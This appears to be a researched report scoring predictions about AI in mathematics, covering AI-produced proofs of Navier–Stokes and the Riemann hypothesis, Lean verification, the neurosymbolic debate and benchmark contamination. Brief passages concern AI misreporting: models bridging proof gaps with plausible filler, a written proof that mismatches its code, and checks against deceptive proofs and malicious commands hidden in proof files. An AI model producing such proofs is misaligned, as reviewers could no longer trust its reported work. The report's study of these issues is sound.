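Bastounis and colleagues accept that the code shows the theorem to be true, and they do not claim that the paper is wrong. Anders Hansen also thinks that the code accurately reflects a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The dispute does not affect a forecast about whether AI would solve the problem, because one valid proof is enough. But mathematicians who want to learn from the paper have to check its steps themselves.

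### Four thousand problems

On 6 October, OpenAI released hundreds of results from the same unreleased model. News reports counted them in different ways:

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 4,000 | Problems that OpenAI gave the model |
| 722 | Manuscripts in the release |
| 719 | Manuscripts left after OpenAI withdrew three |
| 377 | New results in the manuscripts |
| 372 | Families of results |
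| 127 | Solved problems that had Lean code at the time of release |

Boursorama's *Un modèle mystérieux d'OpenAI réalise des avancées en mathématiques* explains that a family consists of a main result, its consequences and sometimes a second proof. The News International's *AI makes hundreds of math breakthroughs* gives both counts, 377 results and 372 families. Understanding AI reports 706 significant results, which matches neither figure and is probably a count of manuscripts, perhaps after further withdrawals.

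In August, critics complained that OpenAI had published ten results without saying how many problems it had tried. This time it gave the total, and 372 out of 4,000 is about 9%. The actual success rate could be higher or lower, because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough, and some of those may be wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) notes that the company did not say which problems the model had failed to solve.

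People contributed much less to these results than to the Navier–Stokes proof. Nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, which cites Scientific American. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI did not publish the full prompts, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, quotes an instruction to solve the problem even if it is "open". These results, if correct, are therefore better evidence of what a model can do alone than the Navier–Stokes proof is.

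One result concerns matrix multiplication, which takes up much of the world's computing. The method taught in school multiplies two n by n matrices (square tables of numbers) in about n³ steps, so doubling n means eight times the work. The model's claimed method would need roughly n^2.25 steps, so doubling n would mean only about 4.8 times the work. Nobody has found a case where it would be faster in practice.

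The result that astonished mathematicians most was about the Riemann hypothesis, and it was one of the few for which OpenAI used more than one prompt. The hypothesis concerns how accurately one can estimate the number of primes below a given number. A standard formula estimates that there are 78,628 primes below a million, and the true number is 78,498. The size of the error depends on where the Riemann zeta function equals zero. Each zero that matters here has a real part b between 0 and 1, and contributes an error of about x^b to the estimate of the number of primes below x.

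Riemann conjectured that b is always ½, which would keep the error to about √x. Before October, mathematicians could not rule out zeros with b arbitrarily close to 1. The model produced a claimed proof that b never exceeds 7/8, and a second manuscript used another method to reach a weaker limit of 11/12. There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes up to x = 10²⁴. Ignoring smaller factors, a limit of 7/8 allows an error of about 10²¹ in that count, while the Riemann hypothesis allows only about 10¹².

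The result in the October manuscripts became known as the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Alex Kontorovich, a number theorist at Rutgers University, said that a person who had proved it would get "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked". The November proof of the full Riemann hypothesis implies that the result is true, but does not show that the October manuscripts prove it correctly.

OpenAI released the proofs for about two thirds of the solved problems without Lean code, and warned that these proofs might contain errors. All three manuscripts that it soon withdrew lacked Lean code. The advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI had consulted about how to publish the results did not endorse them, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. It is safe to say the model solved many open problems, but the figure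 of 372 is still OpenAI's claim.

### Kakeya, hard computations and half of Yang–Mills

OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. The first is a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, which grew out of the question of how little space is needed to turn an infinitely thin needle around. A set can contain a needle pointing in every direction and still have zero area or, in three dimensions, zero volume. The conjecture says that such a set must still be as large as the space around it by another measure, its dimension. Mathematicians had proved this in up to three dimensions, and OpenAI claims a proof for any number of dimensions.

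The second is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many results in computer science assume. The hypothesis concerns a puzzle with n yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. The task is to find out whether any choice of answers satisfies every condition. Trying all the choices takes 2ⁿ attempts. Faster methods exist, but if the hypothesis is true, there is some number c greater than 1 such that every method needs at least about cⁿ steps. If OpenAI is right, there is no such number, and for every c greater than 1, however close to 1, some method takes fewer steps. The puzzle could still be hard, because the number of steps could still grow very quickly as n increases.

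OpenAI released the model's output for both results. At the end of October, experts had only begun to work through it, so this report does not count either result as established.

The third result concerns the Yang–Mills problem, one of the Millennium problems. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and its predictions agree extremely well with experiments. But nobody had shown that the full theory, without approximations, makes mathematical sense. The problem is to prove that it does and that it has a mass gap, meaning that every particle it predicts has at least a certain positive mass.

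OpenAI claimed only the first half of the problem. It convened a committee of five physicists to decide what to do with the model's 1,147-page written proof, which it withheld in the meantime. On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied, as Mint reports. The physicists had checked that the statement in the Lean code matched that half of the problem, and they published the roughly one million lines of code. They did not vouch for the written proof, which they "do not claim to fully understand" and which remained unpublished.

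This proof also built on a human programme, using techniques that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers had developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped to write the official problem, thinks that ten people like Balaban would have completed the proof by the 1990s. He called it a very important milestone, but said that nothing comparable exists for the mass gap and guessed that a solution is "pretty far off". It is too early to judge that forecast. The Yang–Mills problem requires both halves, so it remained open.

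### Six weeks on the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge's announcement of 20 November consisted of a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean. The code proves the Riemann hypothesis and its generalization to a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. It does not prove conjectures about wider families that are also called the generalized Riemann hypothesis.

He had used an internal version of Claude. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* points out that his approach was very different from OpenAI's single prompts, because he used his own expertise in repeated attempts to get closer to the result. By his timeline, the main work began on 6 October, the day OpenAI released the quasi-Riemann proofs. He and Claude tried various methods for weeks. On 15 November they found a way to combine several of them, and they reached the general version the next day.

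Alpöge says he chose the promising direction and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. One step uses a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one kind of mathematical function into another. Claude suggested the chain's length, according to International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026). Alpöge also admits he has not mastered some of the mathematics in the proof. His account is the only evidence about who did what, and he works for the company that makes Claude. But an expert clearly steered the work for weeks, so this doesn't show that a model could have found the proof alone.

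Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has since described the main argument in 15 steps. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* summarises one of its central ideas, which is to construct objects that must be divisible by very large numbers but can't be very large. For example, a whole number that is divisible by 1,000 and lies strictly between −1,000 and 1,000 must be 0. The proof uses a similar conflict between divisibility and size to obtain estimates that lead to the ½ in Riemann's conjecture.

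Yudkowsky argued that the Riemann hypothesis result is more informative than the earlier ones. Those left open the possibility that AI was only solving famous problems that happened to suit it. The Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance. This is good evidence against selection, though Anthropic has not said how many other such problems its staff tried. It is weaker evidence of what AI can do without experts, since few people could have guided Claude as Alpöge did.

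On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written, without AI, a 900-page draft proof of the hypothesis. Masullo said the draft was far from ready.

### Checking 17 million lines

After Alpöge released the code, members of the Lean and Mathlib communities compared its statement of the Riemann hypothesis with the existing definition in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches that definition exactly. Mathlib is the code's only direct dependency, so he could not have put an easier definition in another library.

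Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a log of his own checks. He compiled all 175,187 files without errors and looked for hidden assumptions, since a dishonest or careless proof might assume the hypothesis, or something just as strong, as an axiom. The code uses only Lean's three standard axioms, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026).

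Sutherland then ran separate proof checkers. The checker nanoda accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes, and con-leche did so in just over three. A third, lean4lean, at first stopped on five files because they needed more steps than it allowed, but it passed them once he raised the limit.

The checking process also had safeguards against deceptive proofs. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that the checkers worked on an exported copy of the proof, so they were not exposed to any malicious commands in the original files. Con-leche and a similar checker, con-ron, also come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. On 21 November, the communities certified the statement and the proof of the classical hypothesis.

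On 22 November, Lean's official kernel was still rechecking the full exported copy in Sutherland's run, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a report on a Russian technology site. This was an extra precaution, since several independent checkers had already accepted the copy.

The proof soon became much shorter. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce one version of about 300,000 lines, meant to be readable, and another of about 76,000. The next day, Rubinstein checked the shorter version and found no errors, according to *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). On 23 November, Alpöge said he had been joking when he wrote that his attempts to get a readable text from Claude came to over 250,000 pages, and he apologised.

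The written versions have been checked much less than the code. Rubinstein's account had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still lacked proofs of several steps. Two longer ones run to 1,687 and 1,155 pages, but AI did much of the writing, and nobody had fully reviewed either by the start of December. The mismatch in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper is a good reason not to assume that the written versions are correct just because the code is.

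On 29 November, Axiom Math announced an extension of the method to further functions. This result also calls for more caution, because its code assumes three outside theorems as axioms and someone still has to confirm that these axioms match the published theorems.

### What the forecasts meant by "solved"

By early December, the Clay Institute had not decided whether to award Alpöge its prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that "the rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He called the announcement historic but expected that understanding the proof would take time. OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the Navier–Stokes prize.

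The superforecasters' 10% was probably the chance of a convincing proof, with or without the institute's approval. Because of the institute's two-year wait, a question that required its approval by the end of 2026 could only have had the answer "no". If a convincing proof was enough, the event happened, and the forecast has a Brier score of (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, slightly better than Christiano's 0.85 for olympiad gold. One such miss does not show that the forecasters were badly calibrated, but it fits the earlier pattern on the MATH dataset and the olympiad, where good forecasters also gave the actual result a low probability.

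Tao's date of 2050 was 24 years too late, but he offered it as speculation about when something might happen, which does not rule out an earlier date. If 2035 was the median of a range of forecasts, those forecasts could still have left some chance for 2026. The markets' "low odds" can't be scored without a figure.

In March, Tao told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that mathematicians were fairly sure a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would require someone to create a new type of mathematics or discover a new connection between areas that had seemed unrelated. The proof is compatible with this. Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist in France, wrote that it "basically contains all number theory produced in the last 50 years", which makes new connections look more likely than a new type of mathematics. Specialists will have to work through the argument to determine whether the connections are new.

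## Whether results obtained with tools and proof checkers count

Mathematicians trusted the biggest AI proofs of autumn 2026 largely because Lean, an ordinary program that follows explicit rules, had accepted them. Marcus has long argued that neural networks will reason reliably only when engineers combine them with such programs. This approach is called neurosymbolic AI because logic, algebra and computer code all work on symbols by fixed rules. If Marcus is right, much of AI's success in mathematics supports the sceptics, since language models did not achieve it by themselves.

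### The argument for hybrid systems

In his 2024 essay on AlphaProof, Marcus argued that language models can't check their own work, so people must either abandon them or build them into larger systems. He praised AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry as hybrids in which a language model suggests steps and a symbolic program checks them.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two pioneers of neural networks, had dismissed the idea of combining them with symbolic systems. Hinton compared it to adding electricity to a petrol engine instead of building an electric car. LeCun objected that neural networks learn through small adjustments that each make the result slightly better, whereas a step in a proof is either valid or invalid and can't be slightly improved. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by adjusting how likely the model is to choose each step. That probability can rise gradually even if the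 proof checker only answers yes or no.

Marcus returned to the subject in July 2025 with *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*. Both o3 and Grok 4 can write a Python program, run it and use the result. xAI's Grok 4 did much better with tools than without on a mathematics contest and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Marcus also describes a crossword in which ChatGPT, without code, reported the word REACT where its grid read RCRCT. With code, o3 filled such grids correctly. He concluded that pure language models "can't reliably apply algorithms".

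By November 2026 he was accusing AI companies of hiding how much they depend on conventional programming. Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) reports the accusation alongside a study of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, whose code had leaked in March. The study estimated that 98.4% of the code was infrastructure around a simple loop, in which the model requests an action and the program carries it out. This percentage is a poor measure of how much of the thinking the model does, because the infrastructure manages permissions, tools and memory without understanding the task, as the article points out.

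The 2025 olympiad results are the main evidence on the other side. According to The Decoder's *AI Math Olympiad wins revive the debate over symbols, reasoning*, both gold-medal systems reportedly used no symbolic tools while solving the problems, although proof checkers may have played a part in their training. Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in the article that advocates of hybrid neural-symbolic systems have intelligence backwards. He says people learn to use algebra and Lean as tools and do much of their thinking by intuition about what the symbols mean. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, told Nature that adding a hand-crafted symbolic part is "probably a mistake".

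The dispute is partly about what "neurosymbolic" means. Marcus calls a system neurosymbolic if it uses a code interpreter, but he also says that reasoning models borrow from the symbolic tradition when they search through several solutions and combine the results, or when they train on data generated by symbolic rules. Nearly every recent model does at least one of these things, so if they all count as neurosymbolic, almost no success by a recent model could count against his view.

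The narrow definition requires a symbolic program to run while the system solves the problem. Under that definition, his claim that language models need such help to check their work failed for olympiad proofs. GPT-5.4 marked other models' olympiad proofs about as well as people did. The claim about algorithms has held up better, because the leading models of 2025 still made mistakes when adding long numbers without code.

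### Four uses of a symbolic program

When a model uses a calculator or code interpreter to solve a problem, the tool does part of the work. GPT-4 scored 84.3% on the MATH dataset with a code interpreter, for example, but that score doesn't measure how many of the problems it would have solved alone.

Lean can also check each step while a system searches for a proof, as it does in AlphaProof. This stops the system from building on a wrong step, which greatly helps a model that has trouble detecting its own mistakes. Lean never suggests a step itself.

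In training, Lean can supply the reward or the examples from which a model learns. Byron Cook, who leads automated reasoning work at Amazon Web Services, says in El Español's *El futuro de la inteligencia artificial es neurosimbólico, no estadístico* (2026) that companies now commonly train language models on the output of proof assistants such as Lean, and that this improves the models' reasoning in general. A model trained this way may have no access to Lean when it faces a new problem, and its answers are then its own. Such results can refute a prediction about models working without tools, but not one about models trained only to predict text.

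Lean can also check a finished proof. After Claude found its result about the zeta function in August 2026, two mathematicians at Anthropic examined the work while Claude and one of their colleagues produced a Lean version. People have long used computers to check human proofs without crediting the checker with the proof. According to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, Thomas Hales turned to a computer when referees could not certify his proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to pack spheres.

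A proof checker can also help to produce the proof it checks. If a model fills a gap in the original argument while revising its Lean translation, Lean has helped to complete the proof.

A proof checker also matters for long proofs, even if it finds nothing. In July 2026, Kevin Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that AI could not yet write a delicate 150-page proof. He said language models tend to bridge gaps with plausible filler and, unlike a human colleague, have no reputation to lose. Seven weeks later, OpenAI published its 166-page Navier–Stokes paper. Without the Lean code, readers would have had good reason to suspect filler.

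### How AlphaProof learned to prove theorems

AlphaProof needed far more Lean exercises than people had written, so Google DeepMind trained a language model to translate ordinary mathematical problems into Lean statements. Some translations were wrong, but this did little harm because AlphaProof could still practise on the resulting statements, including by disproving false ones.

To prove a statement, the system searches through possible steps. Suppose the goal is to show that the first n odd numbers add up to n². For n = 3, this says that 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. The language model might suggest proof by induction, and Lean would reply with two smaller goals:

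- the claim holds for n = 0, where both sides are 0;
- if the first k odd numbers add up to k², then adding the next one, 2k + 1, gives (k + 1)².

The model could then suggest expanding the brackets in the second goal. Since (k + 1)² = k² + 2k + 1, Lean would accept this and mark the goal as finished. If the model had suggested a step that doesn't apply, Lean would have returned an error, and the search would have continued from another branch. An olympiad problem can need a long series of such steps, each with many options, so the search is hopeless unless the model usually ranks good steps near the top.

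Whenever AlphaProof's search finds a proof that the proof checker Lean accepts, training makes the model more likely to produce the steps in that proof. The improved model can then solve harder exercises and learn from those proofs in turn. AlphaProof trained on millions of problems this way. No person had to mark the attempts, so training avoided the shortage of human markers that Tao had described.

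AlphaProof continued to learn during the 2024 olympiad. It made up variations on each contest problem, tried to prove them and trained on the proofs it found, until it could solve the original. This is one reason it took days.

People had translated the contest problems into Lean for the system. A mistranslation does no harm in a practice problem, but in an exam it means the system solves the wrong problem. Marcus called this human help "a kind of cheat", and others also distinguish it from the AI's own work. The rules of *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?*, a play-money market, accept traditional symbolic solvers as AI but treat any translation of the problem by a person as human work.

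### The prediction that AI would not translate proofs

In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider about AGI*, published on 31 May 2022, Marcus predicted that in 2029 AI "will not be able to take arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature" and translate them into "a symbolic form suitable for symbolic verification". This was the last of five predictions, and the others concerned films, novels, cooking and programming. Musk had said he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the flexibility of human intelligence, by 2029. Marcus offered him a $100,000 bet, which Musk would win if AI could do at least three of the five tasks. Other people joined in within days, and Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) raised the stake to $500,000 in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*. Musk had not replied a week after the original essay.

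Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, accepted a similar bet with Marcus in December 2024. It lists ten tasks, including translating proofs, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. Marcus put up $2,000 and Brundage $20,000. After Litt raised concerns about the mathematical task, they clarified that the AI must translate 20 papers from different areas and succeed with all of them. The papers may rely only on theorems that are already in formal libraries or that take limited extra reading to reach. The two sides suggested a budget of about a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work for each task.

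Whether an AI can translate an "arbitrary" proof depends on what "arbitrary" means. A play-money market, *In 2029, will any AI be able to take an arbitrary proof*, requires success with 75% of the proofs in that year's mathematics preprints. If each paper were an independent test, a system that just met this threshold would have a 0.3% chance (0.75²⁰) of translating all 20 papers in Brundage's test, and a system that succeeded 95% of the time would have a 36% chance. If "arbitrary" means every published proof, no system could succeed, because some published proofs are wrong.

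Automatic translation had improved greatly by late 2026. Anthropic announced a complete formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean, according to Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). Andrew Wiles's proof is among the most famous long proofs of the twentieth century, so this is the kind of task Marcus had in mind. Nature reports that an AI translator also helped people formalize Maryna Viazovska's Fields Medal-winning work.

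But famous theorems get unusual amounts of attention and computing. The same Nature article describes the range of mathematics that people can write in Lean as limited, and quotes Thang Luong of Google DeepMind as saying that "there's only a handful of problems you can formalize". That was before the largest results of the autumn, but even in October OpenAI released about two thirds of its solved problems without Lean code. If translating them had been quick and easy, the company would probably have included Lean code for those too.

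Another question is whether the code has to contain the same proof as the paper. If it does, the kind of silent repair that Bastounis and colleagues demonstrated would count as a failure. A judge who checked only that Lean accepted the right theorem would miss the repair.

The prediction is undecided because its year hasn't come, but it looks likely to fail on any reasonable reading of "arbitrary". In August 2026, the 140 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Will an AI be able to take arbitrary proofs* gave a 95.8% chance that AI would do it before 2030. Brundage's test has an earlier deadline and a stricter standard, so its outcome is less certain.

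### Which verdicts depend on tools

Few of the original predictions mention tools. The table shows the effect of excluding every result that relied on code or Lean to solve the problem. Results where Lean only checked the finished proof still count.

| Prediction | Were tools allowed? | Evidence left without tools | Does the verdict change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No "pure LM" can do arithmetic | No | GPT-3's sums in 2020 | No |
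| The 2021 forecasts of MATH scores | No calculators | Minerva and o1 | No |
| 80% on GSM8K takes 10¹⁶ parameters | A calculator | PaLM and Minerva, with up to 78.5% | No, but the case against it is weaker |
| Errors doom long reasoning | Not mentioned | OpenAI's 2025 olympiad proofs | No |
| AI olympiad gold is unlikely by 2025 | Yes | Both 2025 gold-medal systems | No |
| FrontierMath will last for years | Yes | Little | Yes, it becomes undecided |
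| Research will stay out of reach for a long time | Not mentioned | Probably the unit-distance disproof | No |

If results obtained with tools don't count, the estimate for GSM8K no longer has its most striking counterexample, the model with 1.3 billion parameters, because that model wrote its solutions as Python programs for a computer to run. But Cobbe and colleagues had given their own models a calculator, so it would be odd to forbid one here. It would also be odd to exclude tools on FrontierMath, because Epoch AI let models run Python on the problems from the start, and anyone who expected the test to last for years was therefore forecasting how well models that could run code would do.

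The unit-distance result is the hardest one for Marcus to credit to hybrid systems. In *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, written the day after the announcement, he quotes an email from the computer scientist Cal Newport. Earlier systems had combined language models with elaborate mathematical software. Newport thought the real technical news was that a model had done this kind of work by chain of thought, without anything as elaborate. Marcus called the result impressive but complained that OpenAI had said too little about how the model worked. OpenAI has not published a full list of what the model could use, so the evidence shows only that it was probably not a hybrid.

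### Many agents and human guidance

Terence Tao raised another objection to comparing the 2025 gold medals with human ones. He said in IBM's *The mathematicians teaching AI to reason* that a human solves problems alone, while an AI system can simulate several solvers who interact.

When judging predictions about what language models can do, results from several agents working together should normally count, because the agents are copies of one model and exchange text. LeCun's argument is an exception because his formula describes a single chain of tokens. If only single chains count, OpenAI's 2025 proofs don't, since the team used several agents, and the best evidence comes from 2026. Single agents produced nearly all of OpenAI's October results that year, many of which have Lean code. The Indian Express also reports that GPT-5.6 solved all six problems of the 2026 olympiad in one unsteered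 attempt, though the contest's coordinators did not certify this. By this standard, LeCun's prediction still failed, but about a year later than if multi-agent results counted.

The Navier–Stokes proof depends much more on the number of agents. It cost an estimated $6.5 million, while Besiroglu's bet with Litt allows $100,000 per paper.

Human guidance changes more verdicts on these predictions than tools do. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but says that, as far as he can tell, current AI could not have found it alone. He describes a collaboration of several months, while Alpöge's timeline gives about six weeks for the main work. Either way, the proof can't settle a forecast about AI working unaided. The Navier–Stokes proof is a borderline case, because Quanta Magazine describes the agents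 as autonomous but also as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

Under a strict rule that excludes results obtained with human guidance, no AI had solved a whole Millennium problem by December 2026, so a forecaster who had said that AI would not do so alone by then would have been right. The rule would not change the score of the superforecasters' 10% forecast, because they were asked whether anyone would solve one.

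Anthropic, at least, could also test Marcus's claim that Claude needed Alpöge. It could give the same version of the model only the statement of the Riemann hypothesis, without access to the published proof, and see how far it gets. Later models will be no use for this, because their training data will probably include the proof.

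## How much of the performance is memory

Few laboratories say exactly what text their models trained on. A sceptic can therefore argue that a model does well at mathematics because it has already seen the answers.

Memory can help a model in three ways. A model might recall that each person gets six of Beth's cookies because that problem and its answer were in its training text. It might reuse a known method, applying to Beth's cookies the steps it learned from thousands of other problems about sharing things out. Or it might answer a supposedly open question by retrieving a published proof that nobody had connected with it.

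A test score is misleading if the model recalled the answers, because it may fail on the next problem. Reusing known methods is less of a problem, since people also learn mathematics by practising methods. Retrieving an existing result is useful to researchers, but it isn't a discovery.

### A new copy of GSM8K

The school problems in GSM8K have been public since 2021, so models may have seen them in training. To find out how much this inflates scores, Zhang, Da and colleagues tested models on GSM1k, a new set of 1,205 similar problems (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024). People wrote the problems for the data company Scale AI without help from a language model. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem where the answers differed.

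The comparison works only if the new problems are no harder than the old ones. People shown four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.4 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 old ones. GPT-2, which was released before GSM8K, did about equally well on both sets.

Scores fell by as much as 8% from GSM8K to the new problems, and most versions of Microsoft's Phi and the French company Mistral's models showed a drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K also tended to drop more, which suggests that they had memorized part of the test. But Phi-2, which dropped 6%, still solved more than half of the new problems, so memorization probably accounts for only about a tenth of its GSM8K score.

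The leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models did about as well on the new problems as on the old ones. Their developers might have removed GSM8K from the training data, or the models might have been good enough to solve the problems without having memorized them. Zhang and colleagues prefer the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a gap between its old and new scores, and it seems unlikely that the company removed GSM8K for that model alone.

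Leaks of test questions into training data are still common in small models. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) estimated how familiar four open models were with the text of the MATH dataset. Their contamination scores ranged from 26% to 71%, against about 15% for an older model. These scores don't measure how many correct answers are due to the leak. In *Hubble* (2025), researchers deliberately put test questions, though not mathematical ones, into models' training data. What the models learned from those questions did not carry over to slightly altered versions. Altering a problem should therefore be a good way to detect recall.

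### Changed numbers and irrelevant details

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, October 2024) used this method to make a broader argument. The researchers, most of them at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. In one question, a child has 62 toys: 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and some bouncy balls, so there are 62 − 31 − 8 − 9 = 14 balls. A model that has only memorized the answer 14 will get the question wrong when the numbers change.

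They also made the questions harder by adding conditions. In another test, they added a clause that shouldn't change the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the 25 models.

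| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two more conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesized that "current LLMs are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead try to replicate steps from their training data. This is a much stronger claim than saying that models recall test answers. Changing only the numbers in the questions gave it little support, since this made almost no difference to GPT-4o's scores. The stronger evidence is that scores fell when irrelevant clauses were added to the questions. Several models did not recover even when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same question, although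 some weaker models improved a lot.

Some or all of the drop may be due to chance. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, an ICLR blog post, points out that 100 questions give only a rough estimate of a model's ability. If a model gets 88 right, a standard 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 80% to 93%, which includes Phi-3.5-mini's 82.1% on the altered questions.

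The new numbers were also larger. In the toy template, the total ranged from 100 to 500 and the number of bouncy balls from 85 to 200, so the template could not produce the original question. The critics estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in this kind of problem right 82.1% of the time with Apple's ranges and 86.6% with smaller ones. If other templates also used larger numbers than the original questions, arithmetic errors could explain most of this model's 5.9-point drop.

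Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledged in a later version of their paper that the drops are statistically significant under their own assumptions but not under the critics'. They added that extensive statistical testing would not contribute much to the paper's main point. Most of the 25 models did worse on the altered questions, which gives their view some support. But all the models answered the same questions, so most would also do worse if the altered ones were just slightly harder.

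*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the test with 20 of the open models. The researchers compared each question with its own variants and found a statistically significant change in only eight models. In four of those, the effect disappeared when they allowed for the larger numbers. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote a Python program to do the calculations, which suggests that arithmetic errors caused the drop. For two models, Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, they found no explanation except repetition of learned patterns. A drop that isn't significant may still be real, especially with only 100 original questions, but the study leaves little support for a general conclusion about language models.

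None of this criticism explains the much larger drops caused by irrelevant clauses. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on LessWrong, argues that many such clauses are ambiguous. Someone who mentions five small kiwis might mean that they don't count. Apple had not released these questions, so the post's tests used 945 new ones with clauses written by Claude Opus 4.6. On all 945, scores for GPT-4o and two Claude models fell by almost the same amount as in Apple's paper. GPT-5.5 then judged which clauses were truly irrelevant, leaving 117 questions. On those, scores fell by at most 2 points, which could be chance.

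One clause that passed offered a discount for buying at least 50 anchors, in a problem about a smaller order. A rejected clause reclassified three of a basketball player's three-point baskets as two-pointers, which could clearly change the answer.

The filtering may have made the test too easy. If GPT-5.5 is confused by the same clauses as other models, it will have removed the questions those models are most likely to get wrong. Ambiguity also doesn't explain every mistake in the original study. One question gave current prices for school supplies, asked what Liam should pay now, and mentioned that prices had been 10% lower last year. The correct answer was $291, but o1-preview subtracted 10% and answered $261.90.

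Mirzadeh and colleagues were right that an extra clause could easily mislead the models of 2024. Their broader claim about logical reasoning is too vague to score, because they define such reasoning as the use of logical steps to reach a "novel" goal but don't say how novel the goal has to be. Leading models solved the problems in GSM1k, which were new in content but familiar in type, and the definition doesn't settle whether those problems count as novel.

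"GSM-Symbolic" also suggested that more training data would not improve models' reasoning. After training on 10,000 questions with one extra condition, Phi-3.5 got slightly better at questions of that kind but worse at questions with two extra conditions. The prediction is undecided, because later models had new training methods as well as more data. In the paper's results, o1-preview scored 94.0% on questions with two extra conditions.

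### Contests that no model had seen

Recall made a larger difference on the AIME, a well-known contest. Balunovic and colleagues compared models' scores on the 2024 contest, which was already online when many of the models were trained, with their scores on the 2025 one. They used human results to allow for differences in difficulty. For example, a model that matches the top 10% of contestants in one year should match roughly the top 10% in the other.

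Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 AIME than expected from this comparison. QwQ-Preview-32B, an earlier version of the Alibaba model that gave a wrong final answer on the USAMO, scored about 40 points higher than expected. The gap was much smaller for HMMT, a university-run contest that is less well known and probably less common in training data.

A new contest may include problems similar to older ones. Balunovic and colleagues found that 8 of the 30 problems from AIME 2025, and one of the 30 from HMMT, were already online in a similar form. Most were easy, so they had little effect on the results.

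Changing the numbers can also expose recall on harder problems. *Putnam-AXIOM* (2025) changes the numbers, variable names and wording of problems from the Putnam competition. *GeoLaux* (2025) changed the numbers in 159 geometry problems and found no significant change in models' scores. The models also almost never gave the original problem's answer, which they would have done if they had recognised the problem and repeated the answer from memory.

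Recall can't explain the improvement in olympiad proofs. Claude Opus 4.6 came out before the 2026 USAMO and did far better on it than the models of early 2025 did on the 2025 contest. The systems that earned gold-medal scores at the IMO in July 2025 also worked on new problems, which the organisers had vetted for originality.

Reuse of known methods probably explains much of the models' performance. Olympiad problems draw on a fairly small set of techniques, and a model can train on far more past problems than any contestant could study. Balunovic and colleagues point out that changing the numbers in a problem doesn't test for this reuse, because the altered problem still needs the same reasoning.

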